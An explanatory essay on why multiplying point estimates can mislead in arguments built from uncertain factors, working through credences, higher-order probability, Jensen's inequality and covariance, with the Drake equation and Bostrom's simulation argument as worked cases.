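# Point estimates and distributions in arguments that multiply unknown quantities, with the simulation argument as the test case

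## Point estimates, distributions and two arguments that multiply unknowns

A common way to estimate a quantity that nobody can measure directly is to break it into parts, estimate each part and multiply. The Drake equation, written by the astronomer Frank Drake in 1961, does this for the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that we might detect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument, set out in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), does it for the share of people who live inside computer simulations. Some forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence have the same form. The unknown quantities that go into such a calculation, like the fraction of planets with life, are its *parameters*.

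Most people who do the calculation give each parameter a *point estimate*, a single value. The product looks rigorous because the multiplication is exact, but anyone who relies on it has treated every guess as a certainty. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) make this objection to the Drake equation in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. They add that calling the answer an order-of-magnitude estimate (good to within a factor of ten or so) does not help, because uncertainty about the inputs can spread the output over far more than a few factors of ten. Savage (2026) makes a more general point in *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta*, that the average output of a nonlinear function is generally not the output one gets from average inputs. He argues that projects finish late and over budget because people neglect this. Whether using averages damages a particular argument depends on the formula and on what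 one wants to learn from it, and for some purposes multiplying averages is exactly right.

### Fractions, chances and credences

The numbers between 0 and 1 in these arguments can be fractions, chances or credences. Suppose someone tossed a fair coin ten times yesterday and got seven heads. The *fraction* of heads is 0.7, which is a share of the actual tosses and doesn't depend on whether anybody counted. The *chance* of heads on each toss was 0.5, which is a feature of the physical process. A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, and it can change with new evidence while the fraction and the chance stay the same. A friend who knows that the coin is fair, but hasn't heard the results, should have a credence of 0.5 that the fourth toss landed heads. If she then hears that seven of the ten tosses did, her credence should rise to 0.7, and if she finds a video of the fourth toss,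 it will go to 0 or 1.

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, David Lewis distinguished chance from both belief and frequency. For Lewis, chance doesn't depend on what anyone believes, and it can change with time. A person who enters a labyrinth at eleven and tosses a coin at every fork may have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon, then 26% after half an hour of bad turns, then 78% after some good ones. Lewis also pointed out that a series of tosses with the same chance of heads could produce any fraction of heads, which would be impossible if chance and fraction were the same thing.

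The gap between a fraction and a probability is widest for events that happen once. A coin tossed once has a fraction of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Some fractions are only counts. *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a class containing the entry's author, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle and Mount Everest. Half of them are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to infer that the author is under seven feet with probability one half.

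### Being unsure of a fraction and being unsure of a belief

A commuter who has never checked the 1,000 bicycles parked outside a railway station might be 60% confident that 2% of them have a flat tyre, 30% confident that 5% do, and 10% confident that 20% do, in case somebody slashed tyres overnight. She now has a *distribution* for the fraction, which assigns probability across all the values it might have. (A more careful commuter would allow for the values in between.) The fraction is a fact about the bicycles that an attendant could find out by checking them all, so her 60%, 30% and 10% are ordinary credences in claims that somebody could check.

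The same distribution determines how confident she should be that the bicycle at the end of the row has a flat. She multiplies each possible fraction by her credence in it and adds the results, which gives 0.6 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.7%. Lewis does the same calculation for a coin of uncertain bias. Someone who is 27% confident that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35% and 51% confident that it is 80% should be 62% confident that the coin will land heads.

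Now suppose the commuter says that she is only 70% sure that her credence is 4.7%, and that it might be 8%. It is much harder to say what the attendant should check. He can find out whether the tyre is flat, but neither result would show that 4.7% was correct or that 8% was not. The computer scientist Judea Pearl explains the difficulty in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013). If a credence reports a state of mind, a person has only one such state at a time, and it is unclear what a degree of certainty about it would be. He compares the mind to a thermometer that measures confidence in claims and was not designed to take another thermometer's reading as its input.

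Still, people feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and Pearl thinks this makes sense. He compares a coin from one's pocket with a coin that a crooked gambler made in his basement. Most people would put the probability of heads at 0.5 for both, since they don't know which way the gambler's coin might lean, but they hesitate over the second. Following the statistician Bruno de Finetti, Pearl explains the hesitation by pointing to other facts that would change the assessment. There might be an 80% probability that the basement coin is fair, a 10% probability that its chance of heads is 0.6, and a 10% probability that its chance of tails is 0.6. The average probability of heads is still 0.5, but a confession from the gambler would change it. For the pocket coin, such possibilities are too unlikely to matter.

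For a bet on a single toss, the two coins call for the same odds, because only the average matters. Over several tosses the odds can differ, because the average is no longer enough to determine them. Pearl gives a more extreme example, in which a faulty machine makes coins of which 49% have two heads, 49% have two tails and 2% are fair. The right credence that one of these coins will land heads on its first toss is 0.5, as with any ordinary coin. But the probability of two heads in a row is 49.5%, against 25% for a fair coin, and after one head the credence in another should rise to 99%.

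Philosophers disagree about whether probabilities of probabilities add anything to first-order ones. Henry Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, argues that they do not. A person's credence in an outcome must equal the average of the candidate probabilities, weighted by her confidence in each, or a clever bettor could take her money. The two levels then combine into one distribution over pairs of candidate and outcome. Kyburg's clearest case is a loaded die, where the two levels differ in kind because the candidates are long-run frequencies and the weights are degrees of belief. He cites Brian Skyrms and Hugh Mellor, who hold that higher-order probabilities capture psychological facts that first-order ones miss, and he grants that Chaim Gaifman and Zoltan Domotor have built consistent formal systems for them.

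In arguments that multiply unknowns, it matters a good deal what kind of number each parameter is. A distribution over the fraction of planets with life, like the commuter's distribution over flat tyres, is hard to specify but has a clear meaning. A distribution over one's own probability that humanity will survive has no clear meaning until someone supplies an interpretation, such as de Finetti's.

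### Means, medians and random draws

The commuter's 4.7% is the *mean* of her distribution, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. The *median* is the value that splits the probability in half, and hers is 2%, because the 2% case alone holds more than half. Remote possibilities can affect the mean much more than the median. If she decided that a vandal would have slashed 90% of the tyres instead of 20%, her mean would rise to 11.7% and her median would stay at 2%. A "best guess" could therefore be either the mean or the median, and the two can differ enormously when the possible values span a wide range. When Sandberg and colleagues randomly recombined published guesses about the Drake parameters, the resulting distribution for the number of detectable civilizations had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100.

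Wide ranges also need a different way of spreading probability. Suppose a parameter might lie anywhere between one in a million and 1. A uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to intervals of equal width, would put 90% of the probability above 0.1, which is a strong opinion for someone who claims not to know the value. A *log-uniform distribution* gives each order of magnitude the same probability. This range contains six of them, so values between 0.1 and 1 get one sixth of the probability, values between 0.01 and 0.1 get another sixth, and so on down. The median of this distribution is 0.001. Its mean is about 0.072, more than seventy times as large, because the few high values contribute most of it.

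When a formula has several uncertain parameters, the exact distribution of its output is often hard to derive, so people use *Monte Carlo sampling*. A computer draws a random value for each parameter from its distribution, puts the values into the formula and records the output. After many thousands of repetitions, the recorded outputs approximate the distribution.

Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented example in which nine parameters multiply to give the probability that intelligent life arises at any one star. The parameters are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Using the point estimate of 0.1 for each gives a product of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means an expected 100 stars with intelligent life, and the probability of an empty galaxy is about 3.7 × 10^-44. In the Monte Carlo version, which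 draws each parameter at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time. Several of the nine draws are often small together, and when the product falls to something like one in 200 billion, the galaxy is likely to be empty.

As with the coins from the faulty machine, the point estimates give the correct average, since the expected number of inhabited stars over all the draws is still 100. But the median is only about 9, and the question is about the probability of finding nobody, which the point estimates get wrong by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

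### The Drake equation

The equation gives N, the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that we could detect or contact, as a product of seven factors:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

| Symbol | Parameter |
|---|---|
| R | stars that form in the galaxy per year |
| f_p | fraction of stars with planets |
| n_e | Earth-like or otherwise habitable planets per system with planets |
| f_l | fraction of those planets with life |
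| f_i | fraction of planets with life on which intelligence develops |
| f_c | fraction of intelligent civilizations that we could detect or contact |
| L | average number of years for which such a civilization lasts |

The product of the first six factors is the number of detectable civilizations that appear each year. Multiplying it by L gives the number that exist at any one time. If two appeared every year and each lasted 500 years, there would be 1,000 of them. This assumes that new civilizations replace old ones at a constant rate. The four factors written with an f are fractions, and the other three are a rate, a count and a length of time. All seven may be uncertain.

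The equation matters to the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest probability of intelligent life at each one seems to imply many civilizations, yet we see no sign of any. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the paradox goes away when distributions replace point estimates.

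### The simulation argument

Bostrom calls a civilization *posthuman* when it has acquired most of the technology that we can already show to be compatible with physical law and with limits on material and energy. An *ancestor simulation* is a computer simulation of the entire mental history of humankind, detailed enough that the people in it are conscious. He assumes that a mind does not need a biological brain, and that a computer that reproduced the right processes in fine enough detail would have experiences too. He estimates that one such simulation would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 every second, so the simulation would use less than a millionth of that computer's capacity for one second.

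The formula has three parameters, whose symbols are unrelated to Drake's f_p and f_i. The first, f_P, is the fraction of human-level civilizations that become posthuman. The second, f_I, is the fraction of posthuman civilizations interested in running ancestor simulations, though it is hard to say exactly what this is a fraction of. The third, N_I, is the average number of ancestor simulations that the interested civilizations run.

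Multiplying the three gives the average number of ancestor simulations per civilization, counting those that die out early and those that never run any. Each simulation contains roughly as many people as the original history did. So for every original population there are f_P × f_I × N_I simulated populations of the same size, and the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

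f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

where the 1 stands for the original. Since N_I would be enormous, the product in the formula is also enormous unless one of the two fractions is tiny. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these must be true:

- f_P is close to zero: almost no civilizations at our stage become posthuman.
- f_I is close to zero: almost no posthuman civilizations want to run ancestor simulations.
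- f_sim is close to one: almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The formula so far contains fractions and a count, but no credences. To get from f_sim to a credence about our own situation, Bostrom needs one more premise, which he calls the bland indifference principle. Under this principle, if we knew that a fraction x of all people with experiences like ours lived in simulations, and had no evidence about which group we belonged to, our credence that we live in one should be x. He compares this to a DNA sequence that x% of the population carry without any outward sign. Someone who has never taken a genetic test should be x% confident of carrying it.

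Bostrom did not always distinguish the fraction from the probability. Where the published paper has f_P, the May 2001 draft of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom 2001) used the probability that humanity goes extinct before it becomes posthuman. He took this to equal the fraction of civilizations that go extinct before that stage, unless we had evidence that ours was special, such as news of an approaching meteor. The draft also described f_sim as the "expected" fraction of people in simulations, which the 2003 paper changed to the "actual" fraction. Replacing the probability with f_P changes what a distribution over that input would mean. Uncertainty about f_P is like the uncertainty in the bicycle example, while uncertainty about a probability of extinction is subject to the dispute between Kyburg and Skyrms.

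Bostrom does not put numbers into the formula to calculate the probability that we live in a simulation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) gives that hypothesis a "substantial probability" and tends not to be more specific, partly because a figure could suggest more precision than he has. He thinks the evidence for or against each of the three alternatives is not very strong, and that each should get non-negligible credence.

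## When multiplying best guesses gives the right answer and when it does not

In *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations*, the risk analyst Stanley Kaplan (1981) proposed replacing numbers with distributions throughout, and ordinary arithmetic with operations on distributions, because the inputs to real-world calculations are nearly always uncertain. Some questions can only be answered correctly this way, but for others the extra work changes nothing, because the answer depends only on the means, which ordinary arithmetic gets right.

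### Why the mean of a product is the product of the means

There are two ways to get a single number from a formula with uncertain parameters. The *plug-in result* is the formula's value when each parameter is set to its mean. The *averaged result* is the average of the formula's values over all combinations of parameter values, weighted by the probability of each combination. The two results are equal when the formula is a product and the parameters are independent.

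To prove this, let X be a parameter that takes the values x₁, x₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and let Y take the values y₁, y₂ and so on with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. *Independent* means that learning the value of one parameter gives no information about the other, so the probability of getting xᵢ together with yⱼ is pᵢqⱼ. Writing E for the mean and Σ for a sum,

E[XY] = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢqⱼxᵢyⱼ = (Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ)(Σⱼ qⱼyⱼ) = E[X]E[Y]

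The double sum has one term for every pair of values, and multiplying out the two brackets produces exactly those terms. With a third independent parameter, one treats XY as a single parameter and repeats the step, so the result holds for any number of factors. (For continuous distributions, integrals take the place of the sums.)

The proof holds however far apart the values lie. Suppose a film has to find funding and then reach completion. An outsider thinks the chance of funding is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, and the chance that a funded film reaches completion is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The four possible products are 0.02, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.30, which average 0.12. The product of the two means, 0.4 and 0.3, is also 0.12. If she were far less certain, and thought the first chance was equally likely to be 0 or 0.8 and the second 0 or 0.6, three of the four products would be zero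 and the fourth 0.48, so the average would still be 0.12.

Somebody offers her a ticket that pays $100 if the film is completed. Her credence that it will be is the average of the chances she considers possible, so the ticket's expected value is $12 in both versions of the story. If she dislikes risk she may pay less, but she should pay the same in both. Running 100,000 Monte Carlo draws would also give her roughly $12, with some sampling error. For a bet on one event, multiplying the means of independent parameters is exact, however uncertain those parameters are.

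### Probabilities of probabilities

If the mean is enough to decide the bet, one can reasonably ask what the rest of the distribution is for, especially when it is a distribution over a credence. The dispute about this goes beyond the arguments from Pearl and Kyburg described above.

Leonard Savage (1972), not the Savage of *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta*, met the problem in *Foundations of Statistics* while thinking about inconsistent opinions. Suppose a person considers all 32 results of five coin tosses equally probable, but also thinks that four or five heads is more probable than heads on the first two tosses. These opinions conflict, because if all 32 results are equally probable, the first event has probability 6/32 and the second 8/32. Most people would keep the equal probabilities and drop the comparison because they feel surer of the equal probabilities, but Savage found nothing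 in the theory that made "surer" precise. He considered adding second-order probabilities to do this and concluded that they faced "insurmountable difficulties".

One difficulty, which Max Woodbury pointed out to Savage, is that a distribution over a probability averages out, like the commuter's, to a single composite probability, which then plays the same role as the original one. Another is that if we need a second probability to express how sure we are of the first, we seem to need a third for the second, and so on. Savage thought Woodbury's objection would still apply to an endless hierarchy, because averaging through all the levels should converge on one number.

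Woodbury's objection is right about the film ticket, where the buyer needs only the composite probability. But the distribution can still be useful for other purposes, such as predicting how news would change her credence.

A person's credence about her own present credence is harder to defend. *Higher Order Probabilities and Coherence* (Uchii 2022) shows that higher-order degrees of belief are coherent only if they satisfy an extra axiom: a person has credence p in a claim exactly when she is certain that her credence is p. The commuter who was only 70% sure that her credence in a flat tyre was 4.7% violates this axiom.

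De Finetti's reading, on which the spread of a credence shows how far learning other facts would move it, avoids that trouble but has another. Pearl describes a hidden bell that will ring if and only if a coin lands heads. Hearing it ring would move one's credence in heads to 1, and noticing its silence would move it to 0. If the bell counted among the relevant facts, nobody could be confident in a probability of 0.5 for an ordinary coin. De Finetti himself warned that a clever choice of facts can produce any spread. Pearl's remedy is to leave out the event's consequences and count its direct causes and rival explanations of the evidence. This works for coins, but the spread now depends on which causes the person has put in her model, and Pearl admits that people's sense of confidence shifts with the assumptions they happen to spell out. A distribution over the fraction of flat tyres does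 not have this problem, because the fraction itself does not depend on what the commuter puts in her model.

Brian Skyrms's *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* (2006) is much more favorable to higher-order probabilities. Skyrms considers adding up probabilities of probabilities less problematic than adding up ordinary ones. He starts from the requirement that a person's degrees of belief be consistent over time. Applied to higher-order beliefs, this requirement yields the *martingale property*, which says that a person's present credence must equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. If that average were higher than her present credence, she would already have reason to raise her credence. Her future credence is also an ordinary unknown, since she can wait until Friday and see what she believes.

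*The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference*, a 2019 paper on probabilistic programming, falls somewhere between the two camps. It allows higher-order probabilities but derives them entirely from the original model, as the values that a probability would take once some other variable became known. That seems the most useful way to read a distribution over a credence, and it needs no second kind of belief. In *Higher-Order Uncertainty* (2018), the philosopher Kevin Dorst discusses a different kind of uncertainty, about what opinions one *should* have. For example, a juror who has heard all the evidence may wonder whether she weighed it properly. Dorst argues that such uncertainty is common among rational people and that their opinions at the two levels need not match. If so, the averaging rule that Kyburg imposes may not cover every case of self-doubt.

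The engineers Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, also separate fractions from credences, calling them "frequency" and "probability". To set a scale for confidence, they use a blind draw from a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. They define a probability of 0.632 as the confidence you have that the coupon drawn will be numbered 632 or lower.

Kaplan and Garrick then ask two questions about a coin. The probability of heads on the next toss is one number. The percentage of heads in the next 10,000 tosses is an unknown frequency, so the answer is a probability curve over its possible values. The mean of the curve is the probability of heads on the next toss, but that number alone is not enough to recover the curve. They use this "probability of frequency" when clients ask how confident the analyst is in a risk estimate. Taken literally, the client is asking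 how confident the analyst is in his own state of confidence, which they think has no answer. So they imagine taking the same course of action many times and ask how often the accident would happen, a frequency the analyst can be uncertain about in the ordinary way. In a later lecture, *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) keeps a plain probability for one-off events such as a mission to Mars, and calls probability of frequency the most general and useful format for any situation that repeats or that one can imagine repeating.

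This works best when it is clear what stays fixed and what varies across the imagined repetitions. That is fairly clear for a power plant turbine's breakdowns from one year to the next, but not for the survival of humanity, where two analysts who agree about every fact could imagine different repetitions and draw different curves.

### Best guesses that are not means

The product rule holds for means, but a person's best guess may not be a mean. Suppose a parameter is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1. Someone who thinks in orders of magnitude might guess 0.01, which is halfway between the two values on a logarithmic scale. This is their *geometric mean*, the square root of 0.001 × 0.1. Their ordinary mean is 0.0505.

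With three independent parameters like this, the product of the guesses is one in a million and the product of the means is about 129 in a million. With seven parameters, as in the Drake equation, the product of the means would be about 84,000 times the product of the guesses. The error is always an underestimate, because a geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary mean.

One in a million is still a sensible description of the product. The three parameters have eight equally likely combinations, of which one gives 10^-9, three give 10^-7, three give 10^-5 and one gives 10^-3. One in a million sits in the middle of these. The mean is larger than seven of the eight, and a single combination, the one in which all three parameters are high, contributes 97% of it. Someone who wants to know what the product is probably like should prefer the smaller figure. Someone pricing a bet needs the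 larger one. (How to average the forecasts of several people is a separate question, although the same two kinds of mean compete there.)

Smaller errors can matter too. In *A Perspective on Confidence and Its Use in Focusing Attention*, Heckerman and Jimison (2013) discuss de Finetti's example of a man estimating the probability that his football team will win. He hesitates because it depends on whether the league suspends the star player, whether the field is dry and whether the players get a promised bonus. Once he has put a probability on each of these, and on a win under each combination, the weighted average is 0.53. A bet that wins or loses $5,000 then has an expected gain of $300. Heckerman and Jimison doubt that he would have said 0.53 without these steps. He would more likely have said 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, and at 0.4 he would have turned down a good bet.

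### Parameters that depend on each other

An outsider thinks a new rocket's design is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Each launch has a 0.9 chance of success if the design is sound and a 0.1 chance if it is flawed. Her credence that any one launch will succeed is therefore 0.5, and multiplying gives 0.25 for two successes in two launches. But a sound design would succeed twice with probability 0.81 and a flawed one with probability 0.01, so her credence in two successes should be 0.41. For ten successes in a row, the correct figure is about 0.17, while multiplying ten halves gives less than 0.001.

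The proof fails here because the probability of a pair of values is no longer pᵢqⱼ. The general rule has one more term:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The last term is the *covariance*, the mean of (X − E[X])(Y − E[Y]). It is positive when the two parameters tend to be high together. Each launch's chance of success is 0.4 above its mean or 0.4 below it, and the two always fall on the same side, so the covariance is 0.16. Adding that to 0.25 gives a probability of two successes of 0.41. If the company had fitted one rocket with a good engine and the other with a bad one, and the outsider didn't know which was which, the covariance would be −0.16 and the probability of two successes would be 0.09.

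Nuclear engineers call this effect *state-of-knowledge correlation*, and EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, covers it in its guidance on uncertainty in risk assessments. Two backup pumps of the same model may fail independently, but an engineer who is wrong about the failure rate of one is wrong about the other too. If their shared probability of failing is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019, the mean is 0.01. Squaring that mean gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both pumps fail, but the correct figure, the average of the two squared probabilities, is 1.81 in 10,000. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) analyzes a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, for a pressure tank and shows that the assumed dependence between events strongly affects the probability that the tank fails.

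The outsider can also get 0.41 by multiplying two numbers, without using covariance. The probability that two events both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second *given* the first, whether or not the events are independent. If the first launch succeeds, her credence that the design is sound should rise from 0.5 to 0.9, because the sound design accounts for 0.45 of the 0.5 probability she gave to that success. Her credence in a second success is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so her credence that both launches succeed is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41.

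A properly conditional credence already accounts for the dependence between steps, so a critic who objects that the steps are correlated is asking for a correction the author has already made. Adding the covariance would count the dependence twice and give 0.57, which is too high. The critic can still reasonably ask whether the author really imagined the earlier steps as having happened before judging the next one.

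A conditional *fraction* is different. Suppose a thousand companies each used this same design for two launches. Among those whose first launch succeeded, the fraction whose second launch succeeds would be about 0.9 if the design is sound and about 0.1 if it is flawed. Before any launch, the mean of the outsider's distribution for that fraction is still 0.5, even though the fraction is conditional on a first success. Several factors in the Drake equation, and f_I in the simulation argument, are likewise fractions of the cases that got through an earlier step. Defining them this way is not enough to justify multiplying their means, because one's uncertainty about the different fractions also has to be independent. Someone who thinks that whatever helps civilizations survive would also make them lose interest in ancestor simulations should not treat f_P and f_I as independent.

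### Curved functions and Jensen's inequality

Savage points out that a person can be sure that the probability of heads on the first toss of a penny is one half without thinking the penny fair. She might be convinced that it is a trick penny that always lands heads or always lands tails. If she thinks the two equally likely, her probability of ten heads in ten tosses should be 0.5. Raising the mean probability of heads, 0.5, to the tenth power instead gives 1 in 1,024.

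The mean of 0.5 is correct, and no second parameter is involved. The plug-in result is wrong because the probability of ten heads, p^10, is a curved function of the penny's chance of heads, p. At p = 0.5, p^10 is about 0.001. But the penny's actual p is either 0 or 1, so p^10 is also either 0 or 1, and its average is 0.5.

*Jensen's inequality* gives the direction of the error. If g is a convex function, one that curves upward like p^10, then

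E[g(X)] ≥ g(E[X])

and for a concave function, one that curves downward, the sign is reversed. The proof takes one step. Draw the straight line that touches the curve at the mean of X. A convex curve never goes below that line, so the average height of the curve is at least the average height of the line, and the average height of a straight line is its height at the mean. When g is itself a straight line the two sides are equal, which is why the ticket on the film caused no trouble.

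The probability of two heads in two tosses is exactly m² + σ², where m is the mean of the distribution over p and σ² is its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The variance can't exceed m(1 − m). The trick penny reaches that limit at 0.25, so its probability of two heads is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The machine-learning paper *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies predictors that report both m and σ² for each case, since a predictor that reports only m gives the same output for a fair coin and a trick penny.

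Shannon entropy is a concave function that measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For two outcomes, it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when each has probability 0.5. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that reads an X-ray and assigns a 50% probability that the bone needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, or it may be a clear case in which the model can't determine which of two diagnoses is right. The entropy of the 50% forecast is 1 bit either way. In the second situation, though, each candidate answer is certain and has zero entropy, so the average entropy is 0. Ahdritz and colleagues attribute the gap between the forecast's entropy and the average entropy to the model's ignorance, which better information could reduce, and the remaining entropy to the case itself.

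These arguments often involve curved functions too. The probability that a galaxy is empty is a curved function of the chance of life at each star, which is why Sandberg and colleagues' nine-factor example gave such different answers. Bostrom's f_sim is a curved function of the product f_P f_I N_I, so the mean of the product does not determine the mean of f_sim.

### New evidence

If the owner of the trick penny tosses it once and gets heads, her credence in another head should rise to 1, much as it rose to 99% for a coin from the faulty machine. Someone who had kept only the point estimate of 0.5 for the penny's chance of heads would still say 0.5 after a thousand heads.

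Savage gives the general result, using de Finetti's work on sequences of events whose order makes no difference to the person judging them. Such a person can treat the sequence as if each event had the same unknown chance p, with a distribution over p. Past outcomes will affect her beliefs about later ones unless that distribution puts all its weight on a single value. If she uses a point estimate in place of a distribution, she is therefore claiming that no run of outcomes would change her mind. Likewise, if her distribution gives some set of values of p a probability of zero, no amount of evidence will raise it.

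Between these extremes, evidence shifts the weights gradually. The outsider's credence that the next rocket launch will succeed is 0.5 before the first launch, 0.82 after one success and 0.89 after two. At each step, her credence equals the expected value of her next credence, which is the martingale property that Skyrms derives. Before the first launch, she expects to move to 0.82 after a success or 0.18 after a failure, and these average 0.5. Her credence of 0.5 is therefore correct for betting on that launch, though she should fully expect to abandon it once she sees the result.

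Sometimes we can't get the evidence that would distinguish two distributions. Ahdritz and colleagues suppose that a model gives "cast" a 50% probability for each X-ray in a large batch, and that each X-ray comes with one doctor's verdict. About half the verdicts will be "cast" whether all the scans are ambiguous or half clearly call for a cast and half clearly don't, so we can't tell which is true. Two independent verdicts per scan would make it easy to tell, because doctors would disagree on about half of the ambiguous scans and never on the clear ones. But some outcomes, such as what eventually happens to a patient, occur only once, so we can't collect a second observation.

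### Which parameter is worth investigating

Learning a parameter's value helps with a decision only if some value it might have would change the choice. A wide distribution is therefore not enough to justify more research for that decision.

If the $100 ticket in the film example costs $10, the outsider should buy it, for an expected profit of $2. If she could first find out the chance of funding, she would decline if the ticket turned out to be worth $6 and make $8 if it turned out to be worth $18. Her expected profit would rise to $4, so the information is worth $2. If she could find out the chance of completion instead, the ticket would be worth either $4 or $20, her expected profit would be $5, and the information would be worth $3. Both chances lie 0.2 above or below their means, but the chance of completion has the smaller mean, so its proportional uncertainty is larger. In a product,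 proportional uncertainty matters rather than absolute uncertainty, because doubling any factor doubles the answer.

At a price of $3, learning either chance alone is worth nothing, because she would buy the ticket whatever she learned. Learning both would be worth 25 cents, because in one case out of four both chances would turn out to be low, the ticket would be worth only $2, and she would save a dollar by not buying it. Checking the parameters one at a time can therefore miss the value of investigating them together. Heckerman and Jimison recommend calculating the value of information for several uncertain inputs at once, partly because the usual method, varying one input and watching the decision, becomes hard to display when there are many inputs. They compare that value with the cost of the investigation.

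Their football bettor example shows how rough the inputs can be. He has an hour to decide, values the hour at about $50, and guesses that careful thought has an even chance of leaving his probability of a win between 0.5 and 0.6. A Monte Carlo calculation from that guess values the thinking at about $150, so he should spend the hour on it. If he could wait until just before the game to bet, he would know about the suspension, the field and the bonus. Under the worst combination, which has a probability of 0.14, his probability of a win falls to 0.4 and betting would lose him $1,000 on average. The option to wait is worth $140 because it lets him decline the bet in that case.

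Investigation also has to be possible before the decision. Pearl repeats an example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, in which a specialist gives a new patient a 10% chance of stomach cancer, based only on how common it is among patients at that clinic. She may reasonably delay an endoscopy while she still has questions to ask, then go ahead if the figure is still 10% once she has asked them all. Pearl then imagines a patient who refuses to answer anything. The specialist has no more reason to trust the 10% than she did before, but she has nothing to gain by waiting.

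## The Drake equation with uncertain parameters

Multiplying the means of seven independent parameters gives the correct expected number of civilizations in the galaxy, but the Fermi paradox is about the probability that there are no others. Let N be the expected number of detectable civilizations for given parameter values, and suppose that each of the galaxy's hundreds of billions of stars has the same small, independent chance of hosting one. The probability that the galaxy has none is then almost exactly e^−N. It is over 90% when N is below 0.1, 37% when N is 1, about 0.005% when N is 10, and 3.7 × 10^-44 when N is 100. Because e^−N is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that using the mean of N in this formula never overstates the probability of an empty galaxy and can understate it enormously.

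In *SSC Journal Club*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that God tosses a coin, creating 10 billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The expected number is 5 billion, and anyone who reasoned from that number alone would be astonished to see an empty sky, even though the chance of an empty sky is one half.

### Nine modest uncertainties

The nine-factor example of Sandberg and colleagues produces the same effect without an assumption as extreme as God's coin. If all nine factors had their largest value, 0.2, the galaxy's 100 billion stars would include 51,200 inhabited ones. Each factor multiplies this maximum by a random number between 0 and 1. These numbers average one half, so the mean is 51,200/2^9 = 100.

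The typical draw is much lower than the mean of 100, because eight large factors can't make up for one very small one. The product of nine random numbers between 0 and 1 has a median of about 1 in 5,800, which gives the median of 9 inhabited stars. About 82% of draws fall below the mean, and about a quarter fall below 1. Averaging e^−N over all the draws gives the 21.45% probability of an empty galaxy. None of the nine factors is wildly uncertain, since each is within a factor of ten of its maximum 90% of the time.

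### Resampling the published guesses

Astronomers have published dozens of estimates of N, ranging from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them are above 100. Anyone who fully believed an estimate above 100 would have to regard an empty galaxy as practically impossible. Sandberg and colleagues used the disagreement among astronomers as a rough measure of the field's uncertainty. They collected the published values for each of the seven parameters, picked one value at random for each, multiplied them, and repeated this many times.

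N was below 1 in 30% of the combinations. They treat this as the probability that we are alone in the galaxy, because averaging e^−N gives nearly the same figure. In 10% of the combinations N was below 10^-10, in which case we are probably alone in the observable universe, which has tens of billions of times as many stars as the Milky Way. To check how much a few outliers affected these two figures, they recalculated both on resampled data. The first ranged from 27% to 52%, and the second from 0.2% to 20%.

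Resampling also separates guesses that may have influenced each other. Authors tend to expect either about one civilization per galaxy or about as many as the number of years each one lasts. In a later FAQ, Sandberg and colleagues grant that the published guesses are probably both biased and too narrow. They expect an optimistic bias, because sceptics write fewer papers about alien life. They argue that even these guesses leave a substantial chance of an empty galaxy.

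However, a critic who traced six of the lowest values for f_l and f_i back to their sources found that four had been misreported. One was a combined estimate of f_l, f_i and f_c that its author had inferred from the absence of alien probes, so using it to predict an empty sky is circular. Such errors matter most for the 10% figure, which depends on a few very small values.

### Distributions from the science

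Sandberg and colleagues then chose their own distribution for each parameter. All are log-uniform except the one for f_l, the fraction of habitable planets with life.

| Parameter | Range | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1 to 100 stars per year | 2 |
| f_p | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| n_e | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| f_l | 1 − e^(−λVt) | about 100 |
| f_i | 0.001 to 1 | 3 |
| f_c | 0.01 to 1 | 2 |
| L | 100 to 10 billion years | 8 |

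They calculate f_l, the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, from λ, the rate at which lifeless chemistry turns into life per unit of volume and time. If V is the volume of suitable material on a planet and t is the time available, the expected number of such events per planet is λVt, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λVt). If the expected number is 1,000, nearly every habitable planet has life. If it is 10^-40, the fraction with life is also about 10^-40.

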